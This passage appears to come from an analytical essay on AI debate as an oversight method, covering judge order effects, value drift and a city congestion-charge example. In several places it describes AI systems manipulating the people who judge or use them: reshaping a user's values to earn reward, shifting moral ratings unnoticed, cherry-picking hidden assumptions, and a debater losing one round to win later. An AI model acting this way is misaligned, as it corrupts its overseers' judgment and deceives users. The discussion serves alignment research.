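None of this contradicts Theorem 1. Its judge H reads the whole exchange in sequence and may return different verdicts when the same statements come in a different order. A judge who always gives the same verdict on the same transcript is a fixed predicate. But debate then determines which side has a winning strategy for persuading this particular judge, and that strategy can depend on the timing of statements.

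The extreme case is a judge who always sides with the last speaker:

H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1 if Alice made the last statement, and 0 if Bob did

A computer can apply this rule almost instantly, so H runs in polynomial time. In the formula behind Theorem 1, Alice makes the last statement, so she wins every debate and the answer to every question is yes. The answer is therefore yes both to "Should the city cap rents?" and to "Should the city leave rents uncapped?" If Bob spoke last, both answers would be no.

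The theorem still holds because it does not guarantee that every judge suits the problem we care about. This judge does solve a problem in PSPACE, but it is the trivial one whose answer is always yes. Completeness and soundness hold perfectly for that problem, but the verdicts are worthless for the one we care about.

Most judges are less extreme. Suppose a judge scores each side's case out of 100 and, without noticing, gives the last speaker ten extra points. Speaking order then decides the verdict only when the two cases are within ten points of each other.

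Irving and colleagues expected that speaking first might help or hurt a debater, and suggested several remedies. Both debaters could make their statements at the same time. The judge could also hear two debates, with the order reversed in the second, and decide who did better overall. Or the judge could adjust the scores, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points. Taking ten points from the last speaker would correct the bias of the judge in the previous paragraph. Nothing would correct the bias of the judge who always sides with the last speaker, but reversing the order would reveal it, because each debater would win once.

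### Asking one question in isolation

The oracle protocols avoid most order effects by showing the human rater less. In doubly-efficient debate, she receives the disputed query, a text of limited length l, and answers it without listening to Alice and Bob argue. She doesn't need to know who spoke first or which side her answer will help, so neither can affect her answer.

Two order effects remain. The query has to mention some facts before others, and a rater may react differently to an eviction if she reads about the tenant's children before the landlord's debts. A rater who answers many queries in a row may also compare each with the one before, so a 6% rent rise can look modest straight after a 20% one. In the random version of the oracle, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that each response is independent of the others. Developers could approximate this by shuffling the queries and spreading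 them over many raters.

A rater who sees a query in isolation lacks context. For example, the answer to "Is it fair to evict a tenant who is two months behind with the rent?" may depend on whether the landlord left the heating broken all winter, whether the tenant lied about her income, and whether the landlord has been more patient with other tenants. Whoever writes the instructions M has to decide which of these facts to include in the query. Including more of them increases l, and the limit on the verifier's work in Theorem 5.3 grows in proportion to l. If the query describes the whole dispute, the rater is again reading a long text whose wording and order can sway her.

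Isolation keeps out good arguments as well as bad ones. Ruth hears Bob's objection to her rule on promises only if M passes it on.

As a middle course, Irving and colleagues consider a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. They show that debate before such a judge can still solve every problem in PSPACE, but they suspect that people would judge less well this way.

### A settled opinion can hide a changed standard

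In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed checking whether a debate has gone on long enough by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. By the end, further argument should no longer change her opinion. If every new statement still reverses it, debate is not working.

Suppose a judge hears four statements and, after each one, estimates the probability that a rent cap is just. If her estimates are 40%, 75%, 35% and 80%, her opinion hasn't settled, and the verdict depends on when the debate stops. Estimates of 40%, 65%, 58% and 60% would give us some reason to think that a fifth statement wouldn't change her opinion much. The judge who always agrees with the last speaker would fail this test of whether an opinion has settled. Stating an opinion early may make people reluctant to abandon it, so some judges should answer only at the end, for comparison.

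The check measures whether her opinion has stopped moving, but not why. She may have settled because the debaters ran out of good points, or because Alice persuaded her early on that landlords' losses don't matter, so that nothing Bob said about them afterwards had any effect. She would pass the check in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could ask her about moral questions that the debate never touched, once before it, once straight after and again some weeks later.

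One experiment suggests that moral standards can shift within a single conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who has performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating and four with a neutral chatbot.

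When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the scenarios discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the influence, but the evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader.

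The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is also how extreme ratings tend to move when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. A bigger limitation for debate is that nobody argued the other side. An opponent might have cancelled the effect or shifted the participants' values in some other direction.

A debater can influence people by choosing which true statements to make, so an opponent who exposes lies would not necessarily prevent shifts in the judge's standards. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict does not determine what else a debate conveys to the judge.

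### Which version of the judge counts

Suppose Ruth begins a debate believing that Maya may break her promise if Tom would be no worse off. Call her answers at this point O. Halfway through, she changes her mind about promises, and her answers become O′. The instructions M now have two outputs:

M(x, O) = yes, and M(x, O′) = no

Theorem 5.3 holds if Ruth answers according to O throughout or according to O′ throughout, but it does not cover a switch from one to the other. If Alice writes her transcript before the switch and Bob disputes it afterwards, Ruth rules against a line that was a correct prediction when Alice wrote it. Whether this verdict is faithful depends on whether we measure it against Ruth's judgment before or after the switch, and the theorem doesn't specify which.

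Theorem 1 still seems to apply when the judge's values change as she reads. If she starts each debate in the same state and always reacts to the same transcript in the same way, she is a fixed predicate. But her verdict then depends on the standards she holds at the end of the debate. A debater can win by changing those standards, and the theorem does not distinguish this from winning with a good argument.

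Small changes matter less in Theorem 6.2, because its Lipschitz condition limits how much M's result can change when a population's answers change. If K is 1 and debates shift the share of people who say yes to any query by at most five percentage points, yes would still be the correct answer to a question on which M returned yes 80% of the time. But when one person's answer to a decisive question changes from yes to no, the shift is 100 points, and the condition no longer limits M's result.

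The choice between O and O′ becomes practical over a long period of training, because a model trained to predict the rater's verdicts judges most of the debates. Irving and colleagues suggest testing this model by showing the same debate to it and to a person. Suppose the model and the rater agreed on 95% of debates in January but only 80% in June, because she now cares more about tenants. The developer then makes a moral choice, though it may look like routine maintenance, between retraining the model on her recent verdicts, so that O′ counts, and keeping the old model, so that O counts.

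The January verdicts may not have been better. Irving and colleagues hoped that teaching or practice might make people better judges, and a rater who improves this way also changes her answers.

Debaters may even have a reason to change the judge's standards. Irving and colleagues argue that a debater gains nothing by linking one debate to the next, because each is a separate zero-sum game. That is right if the judge's standards stay the same, but a debater who can change them may find it worthwhile to lose one debate in order to win more often later.

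*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple model of how an AI system can gain by changing a person's values. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows a user conspiracy theories, because he hates them. But this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives the system 100 points each time it shows him more, so its total reward is positive from the third step onward. Developers can weaken this incentive by rewarding a system only for the current debate. However, the paper shows that even a system that plans just one step ahead can have an incentive to influence people. A rater's values may also drift without anybody intending it.

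### Telling moral learning from manipulation

A developer could try to avoid these problems by keeping the judge's values fixed, but that would also stop the judge from learning. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor block legitimate ones. Developers would then have to tell the two apart. They could ask whether the judge endorses the change, but her answer may depend on when they ask and what she knows.

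Three cases make good tests. The first is Carroll and colleagues' user who becomes a conspiracy theorist. The second, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI system encourages him, he becomes one, and he hates the life. The third is Walter, a hypothetical judge who thinks that foreign tenants deserve less protection from eviction and would be appalled to learn that he will one day think otherwise. During a debate, he realises that he would object to the same treatment if he rented a flat abroad, and he gives up his prejudice.

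| Does he endorse the change? | Before it | After it | Both times | After learning how it came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user becomes a conspiracy theorist | no | yes | no | probably |
| Walter loses his prejudice | no | yes | no | probably |
| Derek becomes a poet | yes | no | no | probably not |

**Endorsement by the earlier self** protects the user from the conspiracy theories, but it also preserves Walter's prejudice, because at the start of the debate Walter doesn't want to lose it. Carroll and colleagues call this danger lock-in. If the user were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system would have to keep him one to meet this criterion. The criterion can also approve a change that the person will regret, as in Derek's case.

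**Endorsement by the later self** takes account of what Walter has learned, but almost any influence that works would meet this criterion, including the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also describe a woman who asks an AI assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, which is an easier way to satisfy her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the ratings stayed changed for two weeks whether the chatbot had argued for strictness or for leniency. If a lasting change counted as endorsement, the criterion would have been met whichever side the chatbot was instructed to argue.

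It also matters how long after the debate we ask the judge. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave more approval than usual to the conversations that carried more of this risk. Yet some people who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A judge's approval at the end of a debate may be just as poor a guide to what she will think a month later.

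**Endorsement by both selves** is the most cautious criterion. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version, which covers every self that the system could bring about:

for every self, the value of using the system ≥ the value of not using it, as that self judges it

This rules out turning the user into a conspiracy theorist, but it also rules out curing Walter. Carroll and colleagues admit that doing nothing may often be the only policy that passes. Agreement between the two selves also doesn't guarantee that a change is legitimate. Suppose a judge would like to stop feeling guilty about eating meat, and a debater removes her guilt by showing her a misleading film about life on farms. She approves of the change both before and after, but it rests on a deception.

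The user and Walter have identical rows in the table. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that, in their model, the same influence can seem desirable when a different story is attached to the same numbers. We therefore need to know how the change came about, as well as who approves of it and when.

**Endorsement after disclosure** is meant to supply this. Once the judge learns that the film was misleading, she will probably feel guilty again. If Ruth learns that she changed her mind because Bob found an unwelcome consequence of her rule, she has no reason to change it back. Some evidence suggests that people resist influence they have noticed. In most of their debates, Liu and colleagues had one side use a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or fallacies. Participants who correctly identified the manipulative side agreed with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.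 But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had warned them about the bias.

The conspiracy theorist is a harder case. If we tell him exactly how the system changed him, he may reply that it opened his eyes. The system has changed the standards he uses to judge explanations, so disclosure can't undo the change. In other cases, disclosure can undo a change for the better. A judge who learns that a photograph of an evicted family moved her may dismiss her new view as sentimental, even though the photograph drew her attention to suffering she had been ignoring. Whoever writes the explanation also has to choose how to describe the change, since "Bob appealed to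 your emotions" and "Bob showed you what eviction is like" may describe the same event.

Sharma and colleagues use a different standard, authenticity, which compares a person's judgement with her own deeper values. In their example, an AI assistant pressures someone who cares about a forest into the view that economic needs should come first. Her new judgement is inauthentic if it doesn't fit the principles that normally guide her. This standard works well when a debate has changed a judge's opinion about one case but not her principles. If the debate has changed her principles too, we again have to choose between the old ones and the new ones.

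Asking the judge's earlier self about methods is more promising than asking her about conclusions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should let people express preferences about how their own preferences change. Before training begins, a judge might agree that debaters may change her mind with accurate facts and examples of her own inconsistency, but not with flattery or fear. She doesn't have to know what she will end up believing. Walter could accept these terms without expecting to lose his prejudice, and someone else could check whether the debaters had kept to them. But he could also set worse terms, such as refusing to hear any testimony from foreign tenants.

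## What a debate can guarantee about a policy question

Judges who agree on how debaters may influence them can still judge a policy question by different standards. The people who run a debate can sometimes avoid choosing between those standards by having the debaters argue over a claim that depends much less on the judge's values.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to charge drivers to enter its centre. All the figures for this charge are invented. Each year it would bring benefits worth £50 million, including quicker journeys, cleaner air and revenue for the city, and it would impose costs of £30 million on poorer drivers. Let w be the weight on those costs: the number of pounds of benefit to other people that it takes to make up for one pound lost by a poorer driver. The charge is justified if

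50 > 30w

so w has to be below 50/30, or about 1.67. Nora's w is 1.2. She counts the costs as £36 million and says yes. Leo's w is 2, so he counts them as £60 million and says no. They agree about every fact.

### Three claims about one charge

Say that a debate certifies a claim if the honest side can win by defending it. The organisers could ask for any of these:

- Unconditional: "The city should introduce the charge."
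- Judge-relative: "Nora's values imply that the city should introduce the charge."
- Conditional: "The city should introduce the charge if w is below 1.67, and should not if w is above it."

All three need sound estimates of the £50 million and the £30 million and a sound rule for comparing them, but their other requirements differ.

| Claim | What it needs besides the estimates and the rule |
|---|---|
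| Unconditional | a value of w that is correct for everyone, and a judge who holds it |
| Judge-relative | a judge with a settled w that the debaters can predict |
| Conditional | nothing about w |

To test the unconditional claim, the instructions M must include asking the judge whether w is below 1.67. Nora answers yes and Leo answers no, so the city gets contradictory verdicts, as with Ruth and Samuel.

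The judge-relative claim avoids the contradiction because Leo and Nora can agree that their values imply opposite conclusions about the charge. This is also the claim that Theorem 5.3 comes closest to guaranteeing. But it assumes that Nora has a consistent w, and she may not. She may say 1.2 when asked for a number, then judge as if it were 3 when she reads about a night cleaner who drives to work because no buses run. The claim is also of little use to Leo, who wanted to know about the charge rather than Nora's values.

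For the conditional claim, M never asks about w. With fixed answers, what M does depends only on the replies it receives. If Nora and Leo give the same reply to every query M makes, M goes through the same steps for both of them, and

M(x, Nora) = M(x, Leo)

Theorem 5.3 therefore guarantees the same verdict with either judge. The reduction argument no longer applies, because it relied on a leaf judgement that two judges disagree about, and M no longer contains one. Both judges can accept the result and still disagree about the charge.

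They could both still be wrong about the £50 million. But the city can count cars and measure the air during a trial, whereas no trial would measure w. A developer who wanted to keep value judgements out of a safety case, as the UK AISI researchers did, might therefore be able to include some policy questions in this form.

An honest conditional claim will often be less precise than "below 1.67". HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on assessing proposals, advises officials to give a range around each central estimate. If the benefits could be between £40 million and £60 million and the costs between £25 million and £35 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.14 to 2.4. Nora and Leo both fall inside that range, so neither can settle the question from the facts until somebody improves the estimates.

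### Value judgements inside the estimates

The conditional claim is neutral between Nora and Leo only if the £50 million and £30 million figures are also neutral, and somebody had to decide what to include in each.

Take the question of what counts as a cost. Suppose that £20 million of the £30 million is the charge itself. Poorer drivers pay it and the city receives it, so the same £20 million also appears among the benefits. HM Treasury calls a payment a transfer if the payer gets no good or service in return. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials may either count transfers on both sides or leave them out. The benefits exceed the costs by £20 million either way, but the threshold changes a great deal:

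- with the transfer, it is 50/30, or 1.67
- without it, it is 30/10, or 3.

Leo opposes the charge on the first calculation and supports it on the second. HM Treasury requires officials to include transfers when they work out which groups gain and lose, and this is a reason to use 1.67 here. One could also argue that the charge isn't a transfer, because drivers who pay it get a quicker journey.

The answer also depends on whose costs count. HM Treasury defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, and tells officials to consider significant effects outside the area a proposal targets. A city council might prefer to count only the people who elect it. If £12 million of the £30 million falls on poorer drivers from surrounding towns, excluding their costs raises the threshold to 50/18, or 2.78. Leo would change his answer again, this time without any new information about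 traffic.

The length of the forecast matters once there is something to pay for at the start. Suppose the cameras cost £150 million to install. HM Treasury uses ten years for regulations and sixty for infrastructure such as roads, and a charge that relies on new cameras looks a little like both. Ignoring discounting, the threshold over ten years is

(500 − 150) / 300 = 1.17

and over sixty years it is

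(3,000 − 150) / 1,800 = 1.58

Nora, whose w is 1.2, opposes the charge under the shorter forecast and supports it under the longer one. Discounting at the official rates lowers both thresholds but doesn't change her position in either case.

Small risks raise a similar problem. Suppose the charge has a 1% chance each year of driving shoppers away and costing the city £1 billion. The most likely loss in any year is zero, so an estimate based on the most likely outcome ignores this risk. The expected loss is £10 million a year, which lowers the threshold to 40/30, or 1.33. A cautious judge might count a disaster at twice its expected cost, which would lower the threshold to 1, too low even for Nora. HM Treasury warns that the usual ranges often fail to capture such risks, and leaves decision makers to settle how much risk to accept.

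Some adjustments that look like value judgements are empirical. HM Treasury, for example, requires officials to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates because past appraisals were too optimistic. Officials can investigate how large this correction should be by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

### How a critic can expose a hidden choice

Suppose Alice counts only the city's residents and defends the conditional claim with a threshold of 2.78. If M's instructions were to add up the costs to residents, she has followed them, and Bob has no incorrect step to point to. He can contest the exclusion of non-residents only if M has the judge make such choices.

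In a second version of their caffeine example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice, rather than the researcher, propose the plan for the review. She justifies each step and then carries it out, and M requires a check that every step and justification is "clearly correct". In a debate about the charge, Alice would have to write down that she is leaving out drivers from other towns, and why. Bob could then point to that line, and a rater who thinks those drivers matter would rule for him.

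Alice can avoid this defeat by making the choice of whom to count part of the condition. She could claim that the city should introduce the charge if w is below 1.67, or if w is between 1.67 and 2.78 and only residents count. Nora and Leo can both accept this, whether or not they think people from other towns should count.

A debater may also choose among hidden assumptions on purpose. The main example in the October 2026 paper by Li and colleagues is an AI agent carrying out a social-science project, in which many decisions have several plausible options. One abuse they want to prevent is calculating hundreds of statistics and then reporting the most surprising. The four choices about the charge, with two options each, already give sixteen versions of the threshold. If Alice wants the charge approved, she can calculate all sixteen and present the highest. Bob's best reply may be to present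 one of the others and ask Alice to justify hers.

Bob has to raise some objections before the debate starts, including any to F, the agreed rule for combining sub-answers in Li and colleagues' protocol. If F adds up only the costs to residents, he can't challenge that choice later.

Bob also loses if the rater shares the assumption. A panel of only city residents might think it clearly correct to leave everyone else out. To support the claim that people with different values would all accept the result, M should put each step to several judges who disagree, and Alice should lose if any of them rejects it. Bob then has to name a step and a judge who would reject it. This is easy if he knows of one, but a claim that a single rejection can overturn has a high sensitivity ρ, so random checks would rarely find that rejection.

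If nobody exposes the choice, the result depends on M. If M refers the choice to the judge and Bob misses it, the theorem's assumption that Bob can predict the judge fails, and the verdict may be wrong by the judge's own standards.

If M has no step in which the judge makes the choice, the debate is faithful to M and the guarantee holds in full. The council receives the answer "yes if w is below 2.78", with no indication that it leaves out people from other towns. Leo would then vote for a charge he would have opposed if he had seen the full costs.

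### How economists report the weight

Economists have long dealt with the same problem. HM Treasury would call 1.67 a switching value, the value of a single assumption at which a proposal stops being good value for money. In its guidance, the Treasury tells officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option.

It doesn't leave w to each official's conscience, though. The February 2026 text gives a formula for the weight on a group's gains and losses:

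w = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

where incomes are adjusted for the size and make-up of households. The exponent, 1.3, represents how quickly an extra pound becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If the poorer drivers' median income is 70% of the national figure, w is 1.59 and the weighted costs are £47.7 million. The charge passes, but only just. Officials must show the unweighted result beside the weighted one, so the council would see a surplus of £20 million without weights and one of £2.3 million with them.

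The exponent comes from a review of international evidence, which doesn't fix it exactly. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, gives a plausible range of 1 to 1.5 and recommends 1.25. For drivers on 70% of median income, the charge passes when the exponent is below about 1.43 and fails when it is higher. At 1.5, w is 1.71. An economist who reports only that the charge passes hides the fact that the result depends on a disputed choice of exponent.

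The same formula applies to people who gain. Their £50 million should have a weight of 1 only if they have the national median income. If their income is 20% higher, the weight is 0.79, their gains are worth about £39 million, and the threshold drops to about 1.3. The charge would then fail even with the official exponent.

A discount rate sets the weight given to people at different times, much as w does for people with different incomes. In autumn 2026 the UK government cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). A benefit of £1,000 in thirty years is worth £356 today at the old rate and £412 at the new one. In the original example, the rate doesn't affect the threshold because the charge's costs and benefits arrive together every year, but it does once the city has to pay for the cameras first.

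Freeman and Groom think a present value should be a single number that reflects the Treasury's best view of social welfare. They therefore want officials to use one discount rate for any given length of time and level of risk, and not to report how the results vary with the rate. For projects that affect later generations, they would also publish undiscounted yearly figures so that people could discuss fairness separately.

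In effect, this is a judge-relative claim with the Treasury as the judge. The arrangement prevents ministries from each picking the rate that favours their own projects, and a government has some authority to make the choice. But the arrangement is less helpful to a voter who disagrees with the Treasury.

An official view can also be short-lived. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, which recommended weights for people on different incomes (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The office withdrew it in February 2025 (Dudley, 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*). Leaving weights out amounts to setting w at 1, which is not neutral. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends weights as a way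 to overcome bias against people on lower incomes. An analysis that gave its result as "yes if w is below 1.67" would have stayed correct through both changes.

### Objections to conditional answers

One objection is that there are too many conditions to list. Ten disputed choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, and no councillor will read an answer that covers them all.

Most of those choices won't affect the result, and debate is well suited to finding the ones that do. Alice can claim that no other disputed choice would change Nora's answer, and Bob wins if he can name one. He must also be allowed to name combinations, because several choices can change the answer together even if none would alone. With a w of 1.2, for example, the charge is £14 million ahead, so it would take two changes of £8 million each against it to reverse the result.

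The same method can deal with things that have no price. The cameras would record everyone who drives into the centre, and nobody knows what that loss of privacy is worth in pounds. HM Treasury suggests asking how large an unpriced benefit would have to be to justify a proposal, and the same question applies to an unpriced cost. Nora should support the charge unless she thinks the loss of privacy is worse than losing £14 million a year. The list will still leave out anything neither debater thinks of.

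Alice could also make her claim hard to refute by making it too weak to be useful. For example, she could say that the city should introduce the charge if w is below 0.5, which is true but doesn't help Nora or Leo. The organisers should therefore ask for the value of w at which the answer changes, and let Bob win by showing that the answer is still yes at 0.6.

A second objection, which is correct, is that the council can't vote on a conditional, so somebody still has to choose w. But a conditional answer is more useful than an admission of ignorance, because it shows what would settle the question. Leo can decide how to vote without knowing his w exactly, as long as he is sure that it lies between 1.8 and 3.

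The council can also use the threshold to improve the policy. Suppose the city gives poorer drivers discounts worth £12 million, and these don't bring back the traffic. The drivers' costs fall to £18 million, and the benefits fall to £38 million because the city collects less. The new threshold is 38/18, or 2.11, so Nora and Leo both support the charge.

The objection is stronger when an AI system has to act by itself. The system cannot act on "yes if w is below 1.67" until a person supplies w, and the person who supplies it makes the moral decision.

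The hardest objection to answer is that the people who wrote the procedure have already made choices. The rule 50 > 30w assumes that a large enough gain to some people can make up for a loss to others. A judge who thinks that nobody should be priced off a public road will reject the charge whatever the value of w. The organisers could add the condition "if gains to some people can justify losses to others", but M will always depend on some prior choices, including which questions to ask and how to word them.

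No reply removes this problem completely, but the organisers can reduce it by publishing M before the debate and inviting the people who would lose most from the charge to propose changes. The problem is at least as serious for the unconditional claim, which contains the same choices plus a choice of w.

### What debate adds when only values are in dispute

Suppose everyone now accepts the threshold and only w remains in dispute. A debate can't certify the correct w, but it can show a judge something about her own view.

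A debate can expose an inconsistency. Last year Leo supported a rise in bus fares that brought benefits of £13 million and cost poorer passengers £10 million. That makes sense only if his w is below 1.3, yet he now says it is 2. When Alice points this out, Leo may lower his w, decide that he was wrong about the fares, or name a relevant difference, such as new night buses for the passengers who paid more. The debate doesn't determine which he should do, but he can no longer hold both opinions without an explanation.

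Freeman and Groom found a similar mismatch in official policy. The Treasury used an exponent of 1.3 to compare richer and poorer people living now, but 1 to compare people now with the richer people it expected in the future. If one person has half the income of another, an exponent of 1.3 gives that person's gains about 2.5 times the weight, and an exponent of 1 gives them twice the weight. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* listed estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 before adopting 1.0. Freeman and Groom call the two exponents conceptually similar and recommend 1.25 for both. A reader can see that the two differ without knowing the correct exponent. A defender of the old figures could reply that fairness between people living now differs from fairness over time, but would then have to explain why that difference justifies these two numbers.

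Debate can also find a consideration that the judge agrees is decisive. Suppose Bob asks Nora whether patients on low incomes should have to pay to reach the city's only cancer ward. She immediately says no, and that she can't support the charge unless they are exempt. She has always believed that such patients shouldn't have to pay, but had never connected this with traffic. Alice may now reply, and if nothing she could say would change Nora's mind again, Bob has won a two-move debate of the kind described in the 2018 theory. Nora might not have thought of the cancer ward in a month, but she saw at once that it mattered, and her judgment did not depend on the value of w. Another judge might think that patients should pay like everyone else, and Bob would have to find a different argument for her.
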